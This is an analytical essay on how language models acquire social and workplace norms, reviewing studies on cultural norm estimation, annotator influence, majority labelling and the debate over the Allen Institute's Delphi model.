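Companies also write documents describing how a model should behave and use them in training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In the same revision, OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. But a model that is supposed to show care could still tell the designer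 whose idea was stolen either to speak up in the meeting or to wait. If the document doesn't settle which advice the model gives, the training text and annotators' ratings probably will.

| Route | Whose norms could enter | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The people who wrote it | Take models that learned from different text and train them on the same ratings |
| Ratings | The annotators and whoever instructs them | Train copies of one model on ratings from different annotator pools |
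| Written guidance | The document's authors and anyone they consulted | Train copies of one model with different documents |

Comparing finished chatbots can't separate the effects of these three routes, because two companies' models usually differ in all of them. The routes also overlap. For example, when an AI system replaces human raters, its ratings depend on the text it learned from.

### Predicting what people think

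Models are good at predicting what Americans consider appropriate. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) had six models and 320 people estimate how appropriate Americans consider 555 everyday scenarios. The models were clearly more accurate than the average person. *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), a blog post about an earlier version of the research, reports that the best models beat the vast majority of people. Its example scenarios include playing cards in church and flirting during a job interview.

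One reason is that people often gave extreme answers, treating a behaviour as simply right or wrong, when asked to estimate an average. Their errors also differed from person to person, so combining many people's estimates greatly improved accuracy. The models tended to make the same errors as one another, so combining their estimates helped little. A company that replaces five annotators with five models may therefore get something closer to one opinion than to five.

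In September 2026, three of the same researchers published a harder test using the 90-society Global Study of Everyday Norms. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate the average rating that people in each society had given each of the survey's 150 combinations of behaviour and situation. They asked each model every question five times, for a total of more than 67,000 questions per model.

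A model can get the differences between societies wrong in two ways. It can make them too small or too large, and it can put the societies in the wrong order. To measure size, the researchers calculated for each combination

compression = spread of the model's estimates across societies ÷ spread of the survey averages across societies

A value of 1 means the model's differences are as large as the real ones. The correlation between the model's estimates and the survey averages across societies measures order. The table gives the averages over all 150 combinations. It also shows how far each model's ratings were from the survey's overall (negative numbers mean the model was too strict) and how many people were worse than the model at matching their own society's average.

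| Model | Compression | Correlation with the real pattern | Overall difference in rating | Survey participants less accurate than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | −0.32 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | −0.64 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | −0.19 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | −0.44 | 58% |

The models' estimates therefore differed between societies by less than half as much as people's actual ratings did. Suppose people in one society rate a behaviour at 0.5 on average and people in another rate it at −0.1. A model that got the midpoint right but kept only 47% of the gap would estimate 0.34 and 0.06. Users in both societies would see the behaviour rated as acceptable, although the average rating in the second is slightly disapproving.

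The correlations are also low, at 0.23 to 0.33. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a model shown two random societies would correctly pick the more permissive one 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sampling error in the survey explains only a little of the compression and the low correlations. Correcting for it gives compression of 0.47 to 0.54 and correlations of 0.26 to 0.40.

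Within a single society, by contrast, the models' estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. But the 90 societies rank the combinations in much the same order, so a model that had learned one worldwide ranking would do well everywhere without knowing anything about a particular country. The models also exaggerated the contrast between good and bad behaviour, spreading their ratings of different combinations 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people did. General caution with numbers therefore doesn't explain why they understated the differences between societies.

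All four models did better on behaviours that people consider vulgar. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing, but only 0.16 for arguing and at most 0.20 for crying. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers may discuss cultural differences about vulgarity more openly. If so, the pattern would suggest that the models learned these differences from text, since they would be most accurate on the differences that people write about. This explanation is tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

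Asking in the local language helped somewhat. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in the size of differences between societies. But it made some models differentiate societies more without getting the differences right. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

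The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. The researchers asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier, then compared the implied changes with the measured ones in 26 societies. With listening to music on headphones excluded as an obvious case, the correlation with the measured change was 0.35 for Gemini and close to zero for the other three models. Developers therefore can't rely on these models to find outdated labels in an old dataset.

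Most of the survey's participants were students, so some of the apparent errors could come from the survey rather than the models. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the students' answers. All four models now have successors, which may do better.

### Whose norms does a model assume?

Many users never mention where they live. To find out which society's norms models default to in that case, Eriksson and colleagues had them rate the same 150 combinations without naming a society. They then compared each model's default ratings with its estimates for each of the 90 societies.

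For GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each model's default answers were closest to its own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its estimates for Australia, at an average distance of 0.16 points, with the United States next at 0.17. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest. In the models' estimates, the United States ranked between 40th and 81st of the 90 societies for how typical it was, so typicality doesn't explain why the default answers were so close to it.

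The default answers resemble each model's portrayal of Americans more distinctively than they resemble Americans' own answers. When the researchers compared the default answers with what people in each society had actually said, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. This comparison gives weaker support than the earlier result to the common claim that AI models reflect American norms.

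If American annotators had passed their own norms on to the models, surveyed American opinion should have ranked at or near the top for every model. The models may instead treat an English question that names no country as a question about America, and then answer with a flawed estimate of American opinion. The results would look the same whether the models learned this assumption from the text, the ratings or the written guidance.

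The ranking doesn't rule out strong American influence, however, since 24th out of 90 is still in the closest 27%. The comparison also appears to reflect overall strictness, so a model that ranked behaviours exactly as Americans do but rated all of them half a point lower could be closer to a stricter country. GPT-5.4's ratings were 0.64 points too low on average.

An earlier result has the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the accuracy of various rules of thumb, first with no cultural background and then "as someone with" a Chinese, Indian, Iranian or American one. They measured the distance between the two sets of answers, where 0 means identical answers. The distance was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. They conclude that GPT-4 is most aligned with the United States, but both sets of answers came from GPT-4. China's larger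 distance could mean that GPT-4's default is far from Chinese opinion, or that GPT-4 caricatures Chinese opinion when it answers as a Chinese person.

One of their examples supports the second reading. Chinese annotators moderately agreed with the rule "It is bad to work all of the time." When GPT-4 answered as a Chinese person, its most likely response was to disagree.

Asking a model to play a member of a group can also change its answers in ways that have little to do with the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this with ratings of offensiveness, intimacy and politeness, and found that adding a demographic profile tended to push all of a model's ratings in one direction, which wasn't reliably tied to the group in the profile. Without a profile, the models rated politeness at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.58 for people, so a general upward shift brought them closer to the human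 ratings. On offensiveness, models that shifted upwards ended up further from the human ratings. A better match under a persona is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the group's views.

Galarnyk and colleagues compared models with Social Chemistry 101's annotators, using the question about what portion of people would agree with a rule. Nine of the 11 models came closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. Eight came closest to annotators with incomes of $75,000 to $100,000. The researchers conclude that language models align with younger, wealthier adults, but the other three models, including GPT-4o, came closest to annotators with incomes of up to $30,000.

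These differences between groups may also be mostly noise. Galarnyk and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. All the annotators together scored −0.03, so there was hardly any shared opinion for a model to match. Dividing 100 people by age or income also leaves small groups. Because all the annotators were from the US, the comparison couldn't reveal a national bias. A close match also wouldn't show that a model's answers came from the annotators, because many other young Americans might have said the same things in the text it learned from.

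### Generic rules and American drafts

If a model makes societies look alike, we would expect it to also write rules that could apply anywhere. Liu and colleagues tested this with the plots of 20 films from each of China, India, Iran and the United States. People with a background in each country and GPT-4 both wrote rules of thumb inspired by the plots. Other people from those countries then rated the rules.

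GPT-4's rules were about as accurate as the human ones, though slightly less accurate for Chinese films, and they were significantly less specific to the culture. Telling GPT-4 to answer as someone from the country made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already revealed the setting. A general rule such as "it's wrong to betray a friend" is likely to score well on accuracy because almost everyone accepts it, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know how to complain to a manager in Tehran.

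The rules people wrote may have been less specific to their cultures than they could have been. The recruitment platform's workers live in English-speaking countries, so many of the writers had left the culture they were describing. Liu and colleagues showed them national symbols and images of festivals beforehand to bring that culture to mind.

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to write first drafts for human annotators. For each 15-second clip from four American and four Chinese television shows, Gemini 2.0 Pro drafted a norm, labeled whether the characters followed it and described the evidence. Three annotators with long experience of the relevant culture then checked and corrected each draft.

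| | American shows | Chinese shows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fields that annotators changed, by show | 18% to 26% | 42% to 53% |
| Items on which all three annotators agreed | 54.0% | 14.2% |
| Items on which all three disagreed | 8.2% | 40.8% |

Gemini appears to have interpreted the American scenes more accurately, since annotators revised the Chinese drafts heavily, although some of the errors could have come from errors in recognizing Mandarin dialogue and not from misinterpreting manners. The agreement figures are harder to interpret because annotators who leave a draft alone agree automatically, while those who rewrite it can do so in different ways. The American annotators might have disagreed much more if they had started without a draft.

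In a pilot, Varimalla and colleagues asked people to write the norms from scratch. It took too long, and the number of possible norms left a lot of room for disagreement. Drafts written by a model solve that problem, but they let norms pass from the model to the annotators. Someone who would never have thought of a rule may accept it because it sounds reasonable, and the dataset will record it as a human judgment.

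### What models recommend in a conflict

Asking a model to predict opinions or write rules is an indirect test of the advice it would give a user. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) tested 17 models on 2,182 dilemmas about work, family, education and other parts of life. Each dilemma had ten answers, one for each of GLOBE's ten groups of countries. The models chose an answer and explained why, without seeing which group each answer represented.

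Every model chose the Nordic answer most often. On average, they chose it 20.2% of the time, about twice the rate expected from random choice. The rates ranged from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In dilemmas about work, the average was 20.6%. Germanic Europe came next at 12.4%, followed by sub-Saharan Africa at 11.5% and the mainly English-speaking group at 11.3%. The Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) and Eastern Europe (5.6%) came last.

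Rahman and Salam describe this as a Western-centred worldview, but it isn't especially American. The English-speaking answers did barely better than chance and slightly worse than the African ones. If the models had mainly learned the norms of American annotators, we would expect the English-speaking answers to do better.

But an AI model, OpenAI's o3, wrote all the answers from descriptions of the ten groups. Reviewers checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its group, but the "Nordic" answers are still o3's imitations. They may also have been more appealing for other reasons, such as offering a compromise. The article reports no human choices, so Americans, Nigerians and Egyptians might have picked the Nordic answers most often too.

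The models rarely mentioned assertiveness when explaining their choices. It appeared in 5.2% of explanations, according to the article's results section. The abstract's figure of below 3% is also correct, but it measures assertiveness as a share of dimensions cited. Most explanations cited at least two of GLOBE's nine cultural dimensions, and assertiveness made up 2.6% of all the dimensions cited in those. The 5.2% figure is the more natural measure of how often the models appealed to assertiveness. Both figures are very low, since each dimension would appear in about 22% of explanations if models cited two at random.

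This doesn't show that the models advise people to keep quiet, because a model could recommend a calm, direct complaint and justify it as a way to improve performance.

In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a human resources officer at an invented company and wrote emails to solve five problems. In one, a new employee asks for a private office that company policy doesn't allow, and the officer has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. The models' emails were nearly all formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more and included curt ones. When models rewrote people's emails, they moved them towards the same formal, empathetic style.

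GPT-4o judged whether each email solved the problem. It passed 23.5% of people's attempts, 48% of those by the model Qwen 3 and 54% of those by Kimi K2. These scores reflect GPT-4o's judgments, which may simply be biased toward the way models write.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared ten models as judges. Weaker models preferred blunter emails, including ones that reminded the new employee how much more he was now earning, which the researchers considered tactless. Stronger models preferred more tactful emails and agreed with one another more. They may have learned from similar ratings, or they may just be better at predicting how an employee would react. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and five problems at one fictional company are limited evidence about workplace norms.

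In CCD-Bench, models from the same developer usually made similar choices, while models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, fell into different groups. A company's practices therefore seem to matter more than its country. But models from one company tend to share text, ratings and guidance, so any of the three could explain the pattern.

### Changing the raters and keeping the model

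Training experiments give better evidence about cause. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tested reward models, which predict people's ratings, by scoring every word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary as a possible answer to a question and looking at which scored highest and lowest. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured different values from those built on Google's Gemma. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data. Two companies that start from different base models could therefore buy identical ratings and still get models with different values.

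To find out what the ratings contribute, researchers have to change only the raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to questions involving gender, then trained copies of seven small and medium-sized models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

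| Groups compared | What the researchers measured | Difference in the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative raters | Emotional awareness | About 5 points higher with liberal raters |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | About 5 points higher with White raters |
| Female and male raters | Toxicity | About 3.5 points lower with female raters |

The differences, measured in percentage points, are modest, but they suggest that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour even when the starting model, the replies and the amount of data stay the same.

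Models trained on ratings from conservative and Black participants scored lower on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from liberal and White participants, even though conservative and Black participants had rated the original replies higher on it. One possible reason is that training changes a model less when raters already find its replies sensitive. The trained models were scored by GPT-4o-mini rather than by participants, so Black participants might not have found the model trained on their ratings any less emotionally aware.

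The differences were consistent across seven models, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. If the women in the study happened to be unusually sensitive to toxicity, every model would show the effect. Training models on ratings from new samples of women and of men would show how much of the difference came from gender and how much from the particular people.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining the same ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for using only replies on which everyone agreed. Having fewer ratings to learn from doesn't seem to explain the majority vote's weaker effect, because averaging also left one rating per reply and reduced toxicity by 0.229. The majority vote seems to have discarded useful information about how strongly the minority felt.

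Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found a larger effect, but their experiment changed the amount of training data as well as the raters. They trained one copy of a Llama model on 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people, and another on only the 5,737 comparisons made by a panel of 145 people, chosen to match US adults on seven characteristics such as age, religion and education. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on, and picked the panel's model 61.8% of the time.

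Both copies trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model trained on each comparison about 20 times and the other model twice. A third copy, trained on 230 raters from a US-representative subset, went through each comparison about 12 times and ranked between them. The ranking therefore matches the amount of repetition as well as the choice of raters. Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by training the small-panel models for fewer steps, which left the order unchanged. Their main comparison didn't include a model trained on 145 people picked at random, which would have been a more direct check.

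A fourth copy used all the comparisons but gave more weight to people from under-represented groups. This is a cleaner test because the data are the same. GPT-5.2 preferred this model to the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. The test still isn't perfect, because the weighting also stopped people who had made many comparisons from counting for more. The study also provides little evidence about nationality. The panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

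Ratings also teach a model things unrelated to norms. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models trained on people's preferences wrote first replies that were 71 characters longer on average, and people tended to prefer longer replies. After the researchers accounted for length, specificity was the strongest predictor of preference. Raters who would never confront a colleague could therefore prefer a reply that explains exactly how to do it, simply because the reply is detailed. Training on those ratings would then teach the model to recommend confrontation, even though no rater had endorsed it.

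Deliberate attempts to move a model towards a particular country can fail as well. *Population Fidelity* (2026) measured how well models matched the answers of surveyed populations before and after extra training to adapt them to German or Mexican culture. The German training improved the match in 42.5% of comparisons by demographic group and worsened it in 49.7%. The Mexican training had similar results. Even within the target country, each improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons. If training aimed at a country often fails, a company's accidental choice of annotators may not clearly move a model towards their country's norms either.

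None of these experiments compares models trained on raters from different countries, and none covers conflict or emotion at work. They also don't vary the written guidance, so they can't show how much Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec changes a model's social behaviour. The nationality or occupation of annotators therefore has not been shown to explain how a commercial chatbot answers questions about workplace behaviour.

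A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether a model carries its annotators' norms. A developer would have office workers in Japan and the United States rate the same set of replies about workplace disputes, then train one copy of a model on the Japanese ratings and two more on ratings from separate samples of Americans. People in both countries would then judge the advice each copy gives. If the Japanese-trained copy differed from the American-trained copies no more than those two differed from each other, the raters' country would have made little difference.

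## Does majority agreement settle what is appropriate?

A model that faithfully learned its annotators' norms could still give bad advice, because a norm can exist in one country but not in another, and a widely accepted norm can be unjust. A majority label's authority depends first on which question the annotators were answering.

### Three meanings of one label

Someone who agrees that "it's rude to contradict your manager in a meeting" could be making any of three claims, depending partly on how the question is worded.

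| Claim | Question that asks for it | What could show that a "yes" is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| "I disapprove" | Do you personally mind when someone contradicts their manager in a meeting? | Only evidence that the annotator was insincere or misread the question |
| "People here disapprove" | Would most people at your workplace mind? | A survey of the workplace |
| "It is wrong" | Is it wrong to do this? | An argument, for example that silence would put a patient at risk |

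A nurse who believes in speaking up but works on a ward where colleagues disapprove of it would answer no, yes and no. If the dataset stores only "rude" or "not rude", nobody can tell which question she was answering.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators for their own beliefs. The term is unrelated to descriptive norms, which concern what people commonly do. In prescriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators to apply a belief set out in the guidelines, so the label expresses a fourth claim, that the item breaks the rule the annotator was given.

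To show the difference, the researchers had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None beyond the question | 73.9% | 0.20 |
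| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The 94% agreement in the last group shows that people can apply the same rule, not that they share an opinion. Any authority their majority label has comes from whoever wrote the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines at least let outsiders see the rule and dispute it.

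The second group's result is more worrying for datasets about manners. Its question sounded impersonal, but its members probably answered with their own views, since they disagreed about as much as people who were asked for their own views, and on much the same posts. A dataset that asks "Is this rude?" with little guidance may therefore record personal disapproval as if it were fact. This was a small experiment about hate speech, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for etiquette.

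### Measuring what a group expects

The second claim, "people here disapprove", is closest to what researchers usually mean by a social norm. Social sanctions help keep such norms in place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*.

According to a review of her book *Norms in the Wild* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think they should follow it (a normative expectation). An employee might stay quiet in meetings because she expects her colleagues to stay quiet and thinks they would disapprove if she didn't. If either belief changed, she might speak up.

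A norm can exist without majority approval. Suppose seven out of ten employees would welcome open disagreement, but each believes the others would resent it. All of them stay quiet, which confirms what each believes. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If the employees voted on whether they mind disagreement, the result would accurately show that most don't. A vote on whether others would mind would show a strict norm, because it would measure the expectations that keep them silent rather than their own attitudes.

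Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* presents a way to measure such expectations. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earn money for matching other participants' ratings, so they have a reason to report what they think the group recognises as appropriate rather than their own opinions.

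The researchers then used these ratings to predict how different people would behave in versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. They assumed that people value an action a according to

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the person gets from the action, and V is how much they value that money. N(a) is how appropriate the group considers the action, from −1 to 1, and γ is how much the person cares about complying. The ratings explained much of the variation in people's choices, and people were willing to give up about $5 to act appropriately instead of inappropriately. The method therefore seems to measure something that affects behaviour. In a follow-up also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that the ratings were similar whether they came from the person dividing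 the money, the person receiving it or someone with no stake.

A user can learn from N(a) how others will see an action, but not how much weight to give their view.

Paying people to match one another's answers creates the same incentive as clients rejecting unusual answers, and that incentive can make minority opinions disappear. It damages a survey of personal views but suits a survey of expectations. The results also depend on whom people are paid to match. Crowdworkers paid to match other crowdworkers will predict what crowdworkers say about hospital wards. To learn what nurses expect, a researcher would need to pay nurses to match other nurses.

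Even one company can contain more than one norm. Krupka and Weber describe a 2012 study in which Burks and Krupka used the method at a financial firm. Advisers and their supervisors had different norms about how to treat clients, so "people here disapprove" could be true of the supervisors and false of the advisers. Mismatches in the norms people perceived were associated with job dissatisfaction.

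### What agreement can establish

The best case for majority labels is that etiquette is partly convention. A handshake is a polite greeting in some places because people there offer it and accept it as one, not because it is inherently friendlier than a bow. An outsider with excellent moral judgment could still be wrong about how to greet people there. Similarly, if nearly everyone in an office takes public correction as an insult, then someone who corrects a colleague publicly will insult them, even without meaning to. In these cases, the majority's agreement is evidence of the norm and also helps to create it.

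Local opinion has real authority on what is appropriate. A new employee who asks a chatbot how to raise a complaint needs to know how colleagues will interpret it, which they can't learn from a theory of ethics. The employee could lose a promotion by following advice that would work well elsewhere.

Agreement creates a convention only among the people who share it. If most American annotators dislike cheek-kissing as a greeting, their majority label doesn't make it rude in France.

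Majority agreement can't settle what is appropriate when the question isn't one of convention. On some wards, people may agree that it is disrespectful for a nurse to correct a surgeon in front of others. That agreement affects how the surgeon will take the correction, but it doesn't make it acceptable for the nurse to stay silent while the surgeon prepares to operate on the wrong knee. One way to tell whether a rule is only a convention is to ask whether the objection to breaking it would remain if everyone agreed to drop it. Correction would no longer be an insult if everyone on the ward stopped seeing it as disrespectful, but patients would still suffer if everyone agreed that nurses should ignore surgical errors.

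Many norms are only partly conventional. People have good reasons to avoid humiliating a colleague anywhere, but convention largely determines what humiliates them. A majority can tell a user that an angry email will humiliate its recipient in a particular office, but a vote can't establish that humiliation is acceptable.

### The jury argument

Someone might instead defend majority labels by arguing that the majority is likely to find a right answer that exists independently of the vote. The jury theorem, proved by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, assumes that a question has one correct answer, that voters decide independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60%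 of the time, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 51 about 93%.

When voters are more often wrong than right about a question, Condorcet's jury theorem works in reverse, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time with five voters and about 7% of the time with 51.

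When a norm varies by group, the first condition to fail is that there is a single correct answer. Suppose offices in country A accept open disagreement with a manager and offices in country B don't, and 70% of people in each country report their own country's norm correctly. A majority vote among 51 people from country A will almost certainly produce the label "acceptable", which is right for A and wrong for B. If half the pool comes from each country, about half of the answers will be "acceptable", so chance will decide the label even though most people in both groups were right about their own offices.

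A question that names the group, such as "Do office workers in country B generally accept this?", has a correct answer that annotators can try to find. It then matters whether they are right more often than wrong and whether they judge independently. People who have never worked in country B may be wrong more often than right, particularly if they all rely on the same stereotype. Annotators who study the same examples and are paid for agreeing aren't independent. In the extreme case, if 50 annotators copy one who is right 60% of the time, the majority of the 51 will also be right 60% of the time.

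Under better conditions, crowds can estimate public opinion well, as the combined estimates of American opinion in Eriksson and colleagues' study did. This supports using a crowd to find out what people think, but not to decide whether they are right, because nobody can check the crowd's moral verdicts against a survey. The theorem also adds nothing when annotators' answers mean "I disapprove", since each annotator is then reporting only their own attitude.

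### The dispute over Delphi

This disagreement became a public argument when the Allen Institute for AI released its model Delphi in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). If a user typed "ignoring a phone call from my friend", Delphi answered "it's rude". If the user added that the two had just had a fight, the answer changed to "it's ok".

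The researchers wanted to know whether a model could learn moral judgment from examples. They cited a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in people's judgments of particular cases. They later said they preferred examples to rules because rules conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and because a large set of other people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values. But Rawls wanted the considered judgments of competent people, which is a higher standard than a quick answer from whoever accepts a task.

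The figure of 1.7 million also overstates how many opinions the model learned from. About 1.5 million of the examples came from Social Chemistry 101, which 137 people annotated. The researchers had multiplied that material by adding context, rephrasing statements as questions and varying the grammar. For one type of question, they took a crowdworker's rule, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to answer "yes, it is kind". They described this answer as showing whether "general society" agrees, although the rule came from one person.

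Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that users quickly got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from the website after its launch. The website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards users had to accept terms before asking anything.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the project itself as well as to its errors. They argued that a model that produces moral judgments can't be only descriptive, because calling an action wrong means saying that people shouldn't do it. Averaging judgments therefore treats the most common view as correct. Their counterexample was prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe.

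Talat and colleagues also rejected the comparison between pooled moral judgments and a famous contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and their average came very close. They argued that someone can check an ox's weight, but morality has no comparable measurement. Societies revise their morals through debate, so people must be able to see a norm and contest it. Delphi allowed neither, since no particular person held its views or had to defend them. Talat and colleagues called this "populism without democracy". The published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), adds that a descriptive tool should have to be validated against surveys and other established ways of studying opinion.

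Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that Delphi's answers were claims like "people think abandoning babies is bad" rather than "abandoning babies is bad". They argued that the World Values Survey also reports moral opinions, and that nobody thinks it endorses them.

The comparison is only partly convincing. The survey gives the country, the date and the percentage who agreed, while Delphi's answer was "it's rude". The training data also included questions such as "should I yell at my coworker?", which people normally ask when they want advice. A model can report moral opinion without endorsing it, for example by answering "most of the Americans surveyed call this rude", though Delphi's answers didn't take that form. Talat and colleagues overstate their case if they mean that no model can do this.

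Jiang and colleagues didn't take a side on whether crowds can find moral truth. They noted that someone who believes in objective moral truth could compare moral judgments to guesses about the number of marbles in a jar, which improve when averaged. The analogy assumes that people's errors mostly cancel out, but a prejudice that most people share doesn't, and a larger crowd makes the majority's judgment more certain to reflect it.

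Talat and colleagues also argued that conflicting judgments can't produce a consistent ethical system. The reply to this argument is stronger, because moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and adjust both their principles and their judgments until the two fit, a method Rawls called reflective equilibrium. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts this way. A majority vote doesn't either, because it discards the losing view regardless of the reasons for it.

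Fraser and colleagues tested what moral philosophy Delphi had learned by giving it questionnaires designed for people. Its answers put personal autonomy above community and religious tradition, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. This resembles the outlook of young, liberal, educated Westerners, who, as far as anyone knows, supplied most of the annotations. But the underlying language model had also learned from a great deal of other text, so the resemblance may not come from the annotators.

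Delphi also failed to separate morality from taste. Researchers had previously asked 330 people to rate the wrongness of odd but harmless behaviour, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating was 0.2, but Delphi labelled 11 of 16 such cases as wrong. So it sometimes failed even at the purpose its makers claimed for it, which was to show what people think.

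Fraser and colleagues also asked what a machine should do when 70% of annotators consider an action right and 30% consider it wrong. They pointed to an earlier survey in which most people preferred that a self-driving car hit overweight people rather than athletes. Even if the survey measured that preference accurately, it would be a bad reason to program a car that way.

By 2025 the researchers were describing Delphi more cautiously. The earlier paper said that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) use the same figure for how often Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels. They present Delphi as a model of the judgments of US participants, mainly educated white crowdworkers, and say that it isn't ready to guide people's everyday ethical decisions.

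They didn't accept every criticism, and deliberately kept morality and manners together, citing recent work in psychology that finds no coherent line between them. If that is right, it is harder to limit majority votes to matters of convention, because annotators can't reliably sort the cases. But there are still clear cases of each, such as handshakes and surgical errors.

The 2025 paper also describes a version that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". It was 3.7% more accurate on morally extreme questions designed to trip the model up, and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. Accuracy on the Norm Bank would fall somewhat if the rules sometimes overruled the crowd, but the rules may also have introduced mistakes. Measuring agreement with the crowd can't distinguish these explanations. Yet Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence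 of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

### When the local norm is unfair

Suppose a company expects junior staff never to question their superiors, and accepts anger from men but not from women. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether Americans penalise women's anger more than men's, but some workplaces surely do. A woman at this company asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to tell her manager angrily that he has ignored her safety warnings. Surveys could show that her colleagues would disapprove. Whether she should defer to them is a philosophical question with at least three serious answers.

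A relativist holds that moral standards always belong to some community, and that nobody can judge a community from a standpoint outside all communities. An American company that calls another community's norm wrong is applying American standards, perhaps with no better justification than the missionaries and colonial officials who once "corrected" other people's customs. Its chatbot can also spread those standards much further than any individual critic could. Relativism doesn't require approving of everything a community does, because a community can fail by its own standards. If a company's staff believe that superiors owe their juniors protection, a relativist can criticise a manager there who ignores safety warnings.

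The most serious objection is that deferring to the local majority abandons local dissenters. The woman belongs to the community too, so telling her that her anger is wrong "in her culture" means siding with some of its members against others. If "wrong" simply means "what most people here reject", every reformer is mistaken until most people agree with her, and then becomes right even though her argument hasn't changed. Talat and colleagues make a similar point, noting that the end of slavery and the growing acceptance of gay people both began with disagreement. Pluralistic ignorance makes deference riskier still, because the supposed dissenters may be a silent majority.

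A relativist could answer that the woman also belongs to smaller communities, such as her profession or a women's organisation, whose standards support her. But then relativism no longer determines which community's standards should apply to her case. If she can choose the community, the local majority no longer has special authority.

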